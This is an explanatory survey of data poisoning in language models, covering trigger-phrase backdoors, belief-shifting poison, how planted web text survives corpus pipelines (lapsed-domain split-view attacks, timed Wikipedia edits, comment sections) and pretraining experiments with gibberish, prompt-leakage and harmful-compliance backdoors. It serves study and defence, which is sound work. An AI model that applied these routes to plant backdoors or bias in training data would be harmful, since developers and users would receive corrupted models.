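# Data poisoning of language models: trigger-phrase backdoors and subtle distributional shifts in web-scraped and fine-tuning data

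## What data poisoning is and how it is measured

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds crafted examples to a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker chooses. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, contrast it with evasion, in which an attacker feeds a misleading input to a model that has already been trained.

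Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a natural target because developers train them largely on text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) treats data poisoning as the most practical way to plant hidden behaviour in such a model, since the attacker needs to control only a small fraction of the training data. Other methods include editing the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) directly, which requires access to them.

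### Training stages

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable in that context. The model learns grammar, facts and style by repeating this process over billions or trillions of tokens. The process doesn't check whether a sentence is true or who wrote it, so the model learns from false sentences just as it does from true ones.

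Most pretraining text comes from web crawls, in which a program visits pages and saves their contents. Developers extract the plain text from these pages and filter out much of it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one public archive, Common Crawl, supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open pretraining corpus.

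After pretraining alone, a model can continue text but is hard to use as an assistant. Post-training, which makes it easier to use, usually includes supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and preference training on judgements about which of two answers is better. Fine-tuning more broadly means any later training of an existing model on a much smaller set of examples, such as a company's support conversations.

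An attacker can target any of these stages. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) argue that access to post-training data allows more potent attacks but is harder to get, because developers often check that data by hand. A pretraining corpus is too big to check that way.

### Backdoors and distributional shifts

A poison sample is a document or training example that an attacker has placed in the training data to change the model. Data the attacker did not touch is called clean data. Poison samples can affect a model in two quite different ways, as an invented example shows.

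Suppose an attacker writes documents in which all the text after the phrase "marzipan turbine eleven" is in French. The phrase occurs almost nowhere else, so the clean data contain little that would weaken the association. After training on enough of these documents, the model answers in French whenever a prompt contains the phrase, and answers normally otherwise. The phrase is called a trigger, and the planted behaviour it activates is called a backdoor.

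Another attacker publishes many pages that praise Tarnwick, a fictional brand of kettle. Training on these pages makes the model more likely to favour Tarnwick whenever kettles come up. This is a distributional shift, a change in the model's ordinary answers caused by poison samples that use no trigger. When the shift concerns one claim or preference, as it does here, researchers call it belief manipulation. The attacker's pages have to compete with whatever else the corpus contains about kettles, which may be very little for an obscure brand. A topic with so little reliable text that a few pages can dominate it is called a data void.

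The kettle pages affect every customer who asks for a recommendation, while the French backdoor affects only people whose prompts contain the trigger phrase. In practice, those people are the attacker and anyone the attacker can pass the phrase to.

Ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor, because no standard test question contains "marzipan turbine eleven". Zhang and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger. With the trigger present, up to 100% of replies were gibberish; without it, the researchers could not distinguish the poisoned models' replies from those of clean models on the same measure. By contrast, any tester who asks about kettles will see the preference for Tarnwick. But few testers ask about kettles, and those who do need to know what an unpoisoned model would have answered, because recommending one kettle over another is not in itself an error.

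Someone reading the training data, however, would find the backdoor easier to spot than the kettle pages. A document that breaks into French after three unrelated words looks odd, and anyone who knows the phrase can search for it. Each kettle page looks like an honest review, and only the number of them might raise suspicion. Graf and colleagues found a similar difference when they tested synthetic rewriting, in which a language model rephrases web text before training. Rewriting removed the poison signal from gibberish and from documents that taught a model to repeat its instructions, but about two-thirds of the belief-manipulation claims survived.

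Some trigger documents look normal, however. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used two kinds of poison samples to make a model treat the name "James Bond" as a sign of positive sentiment. Some samples had wrong labels, which a careful reader could catch, while others had correct labels.

Backdoors and distributional shifts can also be hard to tell apart. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a trigger can be a sentence or a writing style, and *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes attacks in which a whole topic or situation activates the behaviour. A backdoor triggered by any question about kettles is much the same as a distributional shift. The important question is then whether ordinary users will trigger the behaviour without knowing it.

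### Measures of success

The basic measure for a backdoor is the attack success rate, which is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. If 90 of 100 prompts containing "marzipan turbine eleven" produce a French answer, the rate is 90%. This rate needs a baseline, either from the same prompts without the trigger or from an unpoisoned model, because some behaviours occur occasionally without an attack.

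The measured success rate also depends on how the experimenters count attempts. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) gives results for a single attempt per prompt and for 32 attempts, where one success is enough. On the 32-attempt count, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 22.5% after supervised fine-tuning. A behaviour that appeared in only 1 of every 100 independent attempts would score higher on the same count, at about 28%. Zhang and colleagues similarly took the worst leak among ten generations when they measured how much of a private prompt a model would reveal. Counting this way is reasonable if the attacker can try repeatedly, but it is a poor guide to what happens on a single try.

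Two further measures test whether a backdoor stays hidden. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, used both on a backdoor that switched a model from English to German:

- Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model behaves normally.
- Near-trigger accuracy is the share of normal answers when the prompt contains a similar but wrong trigger, such as "marzipan turbine twelve".

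A backdoor with low near-trigger accuracy fires on inputs the attacker did not intend, and testers are more likely to stumble on it.

Where the planted behaviour is gibberish, researchers use perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens to which the model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) )

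If a model assigns every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Random characters score far higher, because no model can predict them. A fluent answer in French would score low, so perplexity would not detect the invented backdoor above.

Studies use different thresholds and report different statistics. Zhang and colleagues counted a reply as gibberish when its perplexity exceeded 100 according to a separate model, and reported the share of such replies. Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 test prompts and reported the average rise in perplexity, treating a rise above 50 as a successful attack. One result cannot be converted into the other, because a few extreme replies can greatly raise an average, while the share does not reflect how far each reply exceeds the threshold.

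Belief manipulation has no trigger to switch on and off, so it must be measured differently. Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gives to a sentence such as "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" and to the same sentence with the brand names swapped. The attack succeeds if the model gives the attacker's preferred version the higher probability. Because the wording is otherwise identical, differences in length or style cannot decide the result. Graf and colleagues used the same design and averaged the outcomes over 20 pairs that were not in the poison samples, which gives a score from 0% to 100%.

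This score and the attack success rate should not share a scale. A clean model should have an attack success rate close to 0%, while a model with no preference scores about 50% on the likelihood comparison, and a real model may already lean towards the better-known brand. The comparison uses only the relative probability of the two sentences, so the score can be 100% even if the model would almost never write either. It is a sensitive way to detect a shift, but it does not show how often a customer would receive the biased advice.

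### Poison count and poisoning rate

There are two ways to state the size of an attack. The poison count is the absolute number of poison samples, or poison tokens, that the model trains on. The poisoning rate is their share of all the training data. Take 100 poison samples of 1,000 tokens each, or 100,000 poison tokens in total:

| | Dataset of 1 billion tokens | Dataset of 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
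| Poisoning rate with 100 poison samples | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| Poison samples needed for a rate of 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Much of the disagreement about how serious data poisoning is concerns whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned documents in the training data or on their number. If it depends on the share, large datasets protect models, because an attacker would have to publish a million documents where a thousand used to be enough. A larger dataset offers no such protection if success depends on the number, and it also gives the attacker more places to put the same hundred documents.

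The amount of poison in a dataset can be reported as a number of documents or as a percentage of tokens, and the same number of documents can be a very different percentage in different datasets. Souly and colleagues placed 250 poison documents, about 420,000 tokens, in the pretraining data of each of several models of different sizes. They made each dataset Chinchilla-optimal, about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models trained on proportionally more text. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

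Comparisons of poison quantity can also depend on whether it is counted in documents or tokens. Souly and colleagues' poison documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the question-and-answer pairs that Graf and colleagues used to simulate web comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. Equal numbers of the two would differ more than thirtyfold in poison tokens, so a poison count or poisoning rate means little unless its unit is clear.

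### Training data and retrieved text

Many chatbots search the web or a private database when a user asks a question, and add the text they find to the model's prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker can also tamper with the retrieved text, which some researchers call poisoning. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes backdoor attacks that plant a very small number of entries in a retrieval database and work "in a training-free manner".

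Retrieved text, however, influences the current answer without changing the model's parameters. If the Tarnwick page disappears from the search results, its effect ends. Poisoned training data does change the parameters, so deleting the page doesn't fix a model that has already trained on it, and the developer may have to retrain.

A chatbot that recommends Tarnwick may have learned to do so in training or from a web page it just retrieved, and the answer can look the same either way. Asking again with search turned off, where the product allows it, is a simple way to tell. The two routes can also combine. Zhang and colleagues point out that website owners could put a trigger on their own pages, so that a model with the matching backdoor produces gibberish whenever it retrieves them.

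### Early history

Research on poisoning predates language models. Zhao and colleagues credit Barreno and co-workers with the first work on it, and early studies dealt with simple anomaly detection systems. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, then attacked a classifier that separates two classes of data with a boundary. They moved one crafted data point step by step in the direction that most increased the classifier's errors, recalculating the boundary each time. In example runs with 100 training images of handwritten digits, this single point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack used no trigger and caused general damage, which Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, classify as indiscriminate poisoning. It also assumed full knowledge of the training data, which Biggio and colleagues called generally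 unrealistic.

Backdoors in image recognition followed in 2017. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a road-sign detector that read more than 90% of stop signs with a particular sticker as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered signs stayed within about three percentage points of the clean model's. The attacker controlled the whole training process, as a dishonest contractor might. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who knew nothing about the model or its data and could only add a few samples. About 50 poison samples among some 600,000 images were enough to make a face-recognition system identify people wearing a certain pair of glasses as a chosen person, with an attack success rate above 90%. They also measured success with a "wrong key", such as a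 different pair of glasses, which is the forerunner of near-trigger accuracy.

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, applied the idea to text. They added 50 poison samples to the 67,439 training examples of a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, so that it would label negative sentences containing a James Bond film title as positive. When the poison samples contained the title, the attack succeeded every time. They then replaced the title's words in the samples until none remained, choosing replacements by estimating how training on each altered sentence would change the model. A search for the title would no longer find these samples, but the attack still worked 49% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. The attack is built as a backdoor, but its effects resemble those of a distributional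 shift because any reviewer might type the trigger phrase.

Flipping one of two labels is much easier than changing what a model writes. When Wallace and colleagues tried to make a small text generator negative about the iPhone, 150 concealed samples turned nearly 20% of its outputs negative. Their experiments started with the poison samples already in the training set, whereas text on a web page must first pass through crawling, extraction and filtering.

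## From a published page to a training corpus: measurements of the route

Corpus builders discard the great majority of the web pages that a crawler saves, for reasons unrelated to security, such as a page's language or its similarity to another page. This filtering also removes planted text. How much remains depends on the builder's filters and on what the attacker controls.

### Where pages drop out

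*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on a family of open models, describes how the developers built the training corpus Dolma 3. Suppose the makers of the fictional Tarnwick kettle publish a page praising it and hope the page ends up in such a corpus.

A crawler has to save the page first. Dolma 3 starts from 104 Common Crawl releases containing 252.6 billion documents, many of them copies of the same page saved at different times. The releases end in December 2024, so they contain no pages published later. Common Crawl stores each page as the server sends it, without running its scripts, so the archive omits text that appears only when those scripts run in a reader's browser.

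Next, an extraction program separates the readable text from code, menus and other clutter. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares ways of building training sets, tested two such programs against the ready-made text files that Common Crawl supplies. Models trained on the output of either program scored at least 2.5 points higher on the project's main benchmark measure, yet most open datasets used the ready-made files. The choice also matters to an attacker, because one program may keep the comments at the bottom of a page while another drops them.

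Rule-based filters then remove pages from blocked addresses, pages of extreme length, and pages with too many symbols, too much repetition or common spam phrases. A language classifier keeps only English text. Together these steps removed 84.6% of Dolma 3's documents. None of them checks whether a page's claims, such as those about the quality of Tarnwick kettles, are true.

Deduplication removes exact copies, then near-copies, and finally long passages that recur across documents. If the makers of Tarnwick put the same page on a thousand websites, the corpus will keep roughly one copy. From each group of near-copies, the Dolma 3 developers kept the most recently crawled version, so a slightly altered page can replace the older, clean copies.

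Finally, a classifier scores each remaining page for quality, and the developers sample more heavily from high-scoring pages. Some of these pages appear in the training data more than once. If one of them contained planted text, the repeats would raise the poison count.

| Stage of Dolma 3 | Web documents remaining | Share of the crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Raw crawl | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| After rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion | 15.4% |
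| After deduplication | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
| In the final pretraining mix | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

The last row understates the chance that a page with no duplicates will reach the training corpus, because so many of the lost pages are duplicates. It also doesn't account for attackers who can choose which pages to alter, or when.

### Split-view poisoning

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023; published at a security conference in 2024) was the first study of whether an attacker could feasibly get content into a training dataset. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker could already modify the training data. Carlini and colleagues found two ways to guarantee that planted content would reach the dataset.

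The first, split-view poisoning, affects datasets that consist of a list of web addresses. Some image collections are too large to distribute as files, or raise copyright and privacy problems, so their maintainers publish only each image's address and caption. Anyone training on the collection downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps years later, and may get different content from what the maintainer saw.

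This happens because a domain name's holder must pay a recurring fee to keep it, and if the payments stop, anyone else can register the name. The new holder can then serve any image at an address still on the list, but the caption stays the same.

The measurements cover ten image datasets, three of celebrity faces and seven of images with captions. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M for 60 dollars. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Carlini and colleagues report that 1,000 dollars would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets, though their dataset-by-dataset results are slightly lower, at about 0.01% to 0.61%. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. But even on the day COYO-700M came out, 1,000 dollars would have bought control of 0.1%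 of its images, because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect them.

This attack only affects people who download the dataset after the attacker acquires the domain. To find out whether people were still downloading the datasets, the researchers registered six lapsed domains from each one and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. They counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for evidence of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

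To test the effect on a model, they then replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-text model on the result. They replaced 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset. In one test they tried to make the model mislabel a particular picture, and in the other they tried to make a safety filter reject a harmless one. Each test had ten targets, and the attack worked for 60% of them in the first and about 90% in the second.

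These figures do not apply to a text corpus such as Dolma 3. Common Crawl distributes the saved pages themselves, so everyone who downloads a release gets the same text, even if the original websites have since changed. An attacker therefore has to change a page before the crawler saves it.

### Frontrunning poisoning

The second method, frontrunning, relies on timing. Developers normally download Wikipedia as a snapshot, a complete copy that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes at regular intervals, rather than collecting it from the live site. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but other editors reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes, so an edit made at a random moment will rarely affect a training set. An edit that is live when the snapshot program reaches the article, however, stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the site a minute later.

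The program worked through the articles in a regular order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach most of them. They used 18 months of Wikipedia's public edit history to measure how long reversals take, without making any edits themselves, and found that about 32% of reversals took more than an hour.

An edit fails if it arrives after the program has copied the article or if an editor reverses it before then. For each article, the researchers set the chance of success to zero if the edit might come too late, and otherwise to the probability that no one would reverse it before the copy was made. Where the snapshot time was uncertain, they used the value least favourable to the attacker. With the best choice of lead time, the average chance of success over all articles was 6.5%.

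If someone edited every article in English Wikipedia once, at the chosen moment, about 6.5% of the edits would end up in the snapshot. This does not mean that the other articles are safe from attack. The researchers acknowledge that anyone editing on that scale would run into Wikipedia's limits and bans, but an attacker interested in a single article could try again at the next snapshot.

Smaller Wikipedias were often easier targets. Of 35 other language editions, 22 had a higher rate than the English one, and the rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Snapshots of the smaller editions take less time, so they are easier to predict. Developers of models for these languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia because there is less other text.

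English models now depend less on Wikipedia. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential 2018 language model. In Dolma 3's final pretraining mix, a March 2023 version of Wikipedia supplies 0.04% of the tokens.

### Hashes and delayed snapshots

The standard remedy for split-view poisoning is for the maintainer to publish a cryptographic hash of each original image. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different code. The downloader can recompute the hash of each image and discard those that do not match. Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem, and six of the datasets now come with hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download program, which accounted for about three-quarters of the requests they had logged.

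The check is optional, and it rejects harmless changes along with malicious ones. Website owners often resize or recompress images, which changes their hashes. The researchers had an original copy of one dataset with 3.3 million images. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes, so anyone who used the check would lose most of the dataset. Looser "perceptual" hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can craft a malicious image that still matches.

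Adoption has also been uneven. Three more large datasets came out after the first version of the paper, and none of them included hashes. The conference's reviewers had objected that the attack works only where ordinary integrity checks are missing and so reveals no new weakness in security methods. The researchers replied that such checks were missing from every large dataset of the previous decade. Both points are fair. The checks were well known, but developers can easily leave them out when using them means losing more than half the data.

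To counter frontrunning, the researchers proposed two changes to Wikipedia's snapshots. The snapshot program could visit the articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker would not know when to edit. Doing this over 24 hours would protect an estimated 89.5% of articles from an edit that stays up for the average length of time. Alternatively, Wikipedia could delay each snapshot's release and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. With a delay of one day instead of five minutes, the share of bad edits that editors catch would rise from 50% to 90%. Neither change would stop an attacker whose edits look correct to a human reader. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation acknowledged the weakness before the paper appeared.

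These remedies need either an original copy to compare against or an editor who can recognise a bad change, and a general web crawl has neither. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a claim only if it appears on many websites, but they leave the details to future work.

### Comments on ordinary web pages

Someone who can neither buy a listed domain nor time a Wikipedia edit can still write a comment under an article on another person's website. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text placed there would reach a training corpus. They call their method HalfLife, and it splits the inclusion probability, the chance that text placed on a web page ends up in the final corpus, into three factors:

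P(included) = P(page accepts the text) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Each factor is a conditional probability, so the second applies only to pages that accept the text, and the third only to text that extraction has kept.

For the first factor, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced existing comments in the saved copies with invented question-and-answer pairs and ran the copies through the extraction program that Dolma 3 uses, which kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

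They then applied Dolma 3's filters. The rule-based filters passed 28.8% of the pages, the language filters passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left, which comes to about 5.5%. Document-level deduplication made no difference, as one would expect when pages share a comment but little else. Altogether:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the measured factors multiply to 0.13%.

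Much of the loss occurs because most of the web is not in English and many pages are of poor quality, regardless of the planted text. When the researchers left the original comments in place, 7.2% of pages passed the filters instead of 5.5%, a difference they do not consider significant. The filters apply to each page as a whole, so a comment of a few dozen words is usually kept or removed along with the article above it.

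The 0.13% is also an average over randomly sampled pages, 96.6% of which have no comment section. For a page that does have one, the chance is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poison samples sufficed for a backdoor. To get that many into a corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, of which only some 6,300 would have a comment section. Those experiments used much longer documents, however, so the number 250 may not apply to short comments. Graf and colleagues did train models on text of this kind, but they set the poisoning rates directly and did not derive them from the 0.13%.

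The paper compares its result with Wikipedia, which together with its sister project Wikibooks makes up 0.067% of the documents in the Dolma 3 pool (6.67 million out of 9.97 billion). A chance of about one in 750 can exceed that share because it applies across Common Crawl, which supplies nearly all of the corpus and is much larger than Wikipedia.

However, the two percentages have different bases. The 0.13% is a share of raw crawled pages, while the 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering and deduplication. Filtering removes clean pages as well as planted comments. If pages with comments survive about as often as other pages, planted comments could appear in roughly 2% of the filtered documents, so the comparison understates the share this route could affect. But the comparison also assumes that the attacker comments on every available page in the crawl. An attacker who similarly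 tried to edit every Wikipedia article, at the 6.5% success rate for frontrunning, would affect about 0.004% of the Dolma 3 pool.

The first factor is the weakest part of the estimate because it counts any page with a comment section as one that would accept the attacker's text. In a separate count from the same Common Crawl release, only about 23% of pages with comments allowed posts without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%. Moderators and spam filters would lower it further, but neither is visible in a saved page.

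Graf and colleagues tested posting only on private copies of a typical site, because posting on real websites could have harmed the sites and their readers. The comments appeared in both the page and the extracted text. The simulation therefore supports the second and third factors for Dolma 3 much better than it supports the first. A simple countermeasure would be to strip comment sections during extraction, which would bring the second factor close to zero.

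### Advertisements

Online advertising also places outsiders' text on other people's websites, and on a far larger scale, but Graf and colleagues found that it fails as a route into a corpus. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, 0.15% held image banners, and the researchers could not classify the rest. An automated auction normally chooses the advertisement when a reader opens the page, but Common Crawl saves the page before the auction runs.

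A crawler that runs a page's scripts is slightly better at loading advertisements but no better at reading them. The researchers visited 10,000 of the pages with such a crawler. About three-quarters of the advertising slots now held a frame, a separate document from another website whose contents browsers keep apart from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but all of it was automatic topic suggestions and stray program code, and none came from an advertiser.

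The result covers only advertisements that an automated network chooses, not sponsored articles, which a website's owner selects and publishes like any other article.

### Synthetic rewriting

After filtering, some developers have a language model rewrite the text. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects planted text. They inserted four kinds of poison into pages that had passed every filter, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

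| Planted text | Pages tested | What survived rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | 1.2% |
| The prompt repeated after a trigger | 310 | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | Trigger 6.7%, answer 70.0% |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |

The rewriting model corrected gibberish and word-for-word repetition as mistakes. It kept most of the brand claims because it was instructed to preserve each paragraph's meaning, which includes its claims. In the third row, the harmful answer usually survived but the trigger did not. A backdoor needs both, so the remaining text could at most shift the ordinary answers of a model trained on it.

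The 0.13% estimate does not account for rewriting. If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, the figure would fall to about 0.09% for brand claims and 0.002% for gibberish. A developer who kept the original pages as well would also keep the poison. The experiment used one rewriting model and one instruction, so other models or instructions could preserve more or less of the poison.

### Other pipelines and pages found in the wild

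The estimate for comments is based only on Dolma 3's filters, and public pipelines differ a great deal. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran several kinds of text through three of these pipelines. One kind came from Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI set up to feed crawlers fluent technical text and code with deliberate errors. Another came from Nepenthes, a "tarpit" that traps crawlers in an endless maze of pages. A simple statistical generator produces the text on those pages, which reads plausibly for a few words at a time but makes no sense as a whole.

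| Share of documents that survived | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes text (generator trained on web pages) | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |

Poison Fountain's text passed the filters more often than unfiltered pages did in two of the pipelines, partly because only 28% of the unfiltered pages were in English. When the filters removed it, they usually did so because it resembled technical documentation, and they removed genuine documentation even more often. They did not remove any of the texts for containing errors, although human checkers found at least one error in about 70% of a sample.

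The pattern was the same for code. A public pipeline for program code passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from public repositories. This comparison assumes someone first uploads Poison Fountain's code to such a repository.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also tested poison samples from three published attacks, each paired with its clean original. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. Superficial changes to a page's format affected survival far more. One of them reduced survival in FineWeb from 91.9% to 16.4% and had a different effect in each pipeline. The last factor in the estimate for comments could therefore easily be ten times larger or smaller for another corpus.

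Real pages also provide some direct evidence. The researchers identified eight public addresses where, according to Reddit posts, tools of this kind were running. Common Crawl had stored output from three of them in the first half of 2026, 564 distinct documents in all. It had stored nothing from the other five, for reasons that included blocked crawlers and text that appeared only in a browser.

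Getting from the archive into a corpus was harder. The released FineWeb corpus draws on crawls up to June 2025, and only the Nepenthes maze had pages in that period. The researchers searched the parts of the corpus that correspond to two crawls containing 36 of these pages, and found one. Their reconstruction of the FineWeb pipeline passes about 3% of archived maze pages, so about one would be expected. This is a useful check on the simulated filtering, but one page is too few to confirm the rate with any precision.

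The maze's operator controls the whole website and, unlike someone planting a comment, does not need anyone's permission to add text. Its pages were nonsense, with no trigger and no claim to promote. Their arrival in FineWeb shows that unwanted text can reach a training corpus, but the researchers trained no models on the output, so they did not measure any effect.

These measurements come from public crawls and published filters. Commercial developers also run their own crawlers and do not disclose what these crawlers fetch or what they keep. Graf and colleagues caution that such crawlers may differ from Common Crawl in which sites they visit, how often they return and how they filter what they collect. The inclusion probability could be far below 0.13% for a company with strict filters, or higher for one that collects comments more thoroughly.

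## Pretraining experiments with trigger phrases

Inserting text into a corpus helps an attacker only if training on it changes the model. Earlier experiments poisoned small models or the later stages of training, because pretraining a large model is expensive. Zhang and colleagues were the first to pretrain language models from scratch on poisoned data and then post-train them as chatbots.

### Three backdoors before and after post-training

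The models came in five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and followed the design of OLMo. Each trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full OLMo training run. Poison samples made up 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million, and appeared at random positions.

Each poison sample imitated a conversation between a user and an assistant. An outside attacker would not know how a developer marks the turns of a conversation, so the samples used the formats of five other chatbots, none of which matched the format in post-training. The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), both with clean data that taught the models to be helpful and to respond safely to harmful requests.

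Zhang and colleagues called an attack persistent if, after both steps, it still had a measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model. They tested three backdoors, each in its own set of models, and a belief attack without a trigger.

The gibberish backdoor persisted at every model size. The researchers then repeated the experiment, cutting the poisoning rate tenfold each time. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%, which is 1 million poison tokens. They do not claim success at 0.0001%.

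The prompt-leakage backdoor, which made the model repeat the text before the trigger, also persisted. In a real product, that text might include a company's confidential instructions. Clean models can also leak their prompts if a user asks cleverly, so the researchers used a handwritten request of this kind, given to a clean model, as the baseline. The backdoor leaked slightly less than the baseline in the 604-million-parameter model but more in the larger models, where its advantage grew when the attacker could try several times.

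The backdoor for harmful requests did not measurably persist through post-training. Each of its poison samples contained a harmful request, the trigger, and an answer that complied. After post-training, the researchers gave poisoned and clean models harmful requests that contained the trigger. The share of replies that a safety classifier labeled unsafe did not differ consistently between the two groups. This contrasts with earlier work on "sleeper agents", models whose backdoors came from fine-tuning and survived safety training.

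Safety training may have removed this backdoor because it pairs the same kind of harmful requests with safe replies. Nothing in post-training so directly counters the backdoors that make models produce gibberish or repeat their prompts. But the trigger still had some effect, since the poisoned models often answered it with incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models had too little pretraining to write a coherent answer to a harmful request, in which case a more capable model might keep the backdoor. Their experiment cannot show which explanation is correct.

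Later papers do not always report that unsafe compliance failed to survive post-training. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of backdoors in fine-tuning, lists it among the effects of pretraining poisoning that can survive, at poisoning rates as low as 0.01%. Zhang and colleagues found that unsafe compliance did not measurably survive even at 0.1%, and they tested lower rates only for gibberish output.

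The study also has only one run for each combination of seven poisoning settings, five model sizes and three stages of training (105 checkpoints in all), so small differences between sizes could be chance. Its models were weak for their size. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained OLMo model.

The researchers considered a poisoning rate of 0.1% practical because Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of OLMo's training data. An attacker who altered 6.5% of Wikipedia, the estimated share for frontrunning, would poison about 0.27% of the corpus. Wikipedia supplies only 0.04% of the tokens in Dolma 3's final mix, so the same attack would poison 0.0026% of it. That is enough for the gibberish backdoor if the poisoning rate is what matters, but far below the rate they used for the other two.

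### Holding the number of documents constant

The experiment could not show whether the poisoning rate itself matters, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens. A rate of 0.1% meant 100 million poison tokens at every model size, and lowering the rate reduced that count by the same factor. Separating the effects of rate and count required enlarging the dataset while keeping the number of poison tokens the same.

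Souly and colleagues did this a year later, in a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on Chinchilla-optimal datasets, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the Chinchilla-optimal amount. They trained each of these eight combinations of model and dataset with 100, 250 and 500 poison documents at random positions, using three random seeds each time, for a total of 72 models.

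The researchers chose gibberish as the planted behaviour partly because it can be measured during pretraining. Compliance with harmful requests cannot be measured at that stage, because a model without safety training will continue a harmful text with or without the trigger. Each poison document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250 or 500. The threshold for success was an average rise in perplexity of 50, but its exact value hardly matters here because the successful attacks ended with rises of more than 200.

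The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000 poison tokens. The table shows these tokens' share of each dataset and, in the last column, how many documents an attacker would have needed to match the smallest model's poisoning rate.

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoning rate with 250 documents | Documents needed for a rate of 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
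| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The backdoor was weakest in the smallest model, even though that model's poisoning rate was about 22 times that of the largest, so the rate did not determine success. According to charts that Anthropic published with the study, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the 600-million-parameter model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the two largest. With 500 documents, all four models ended between about 355 and 460, and their curves largely overlapped.

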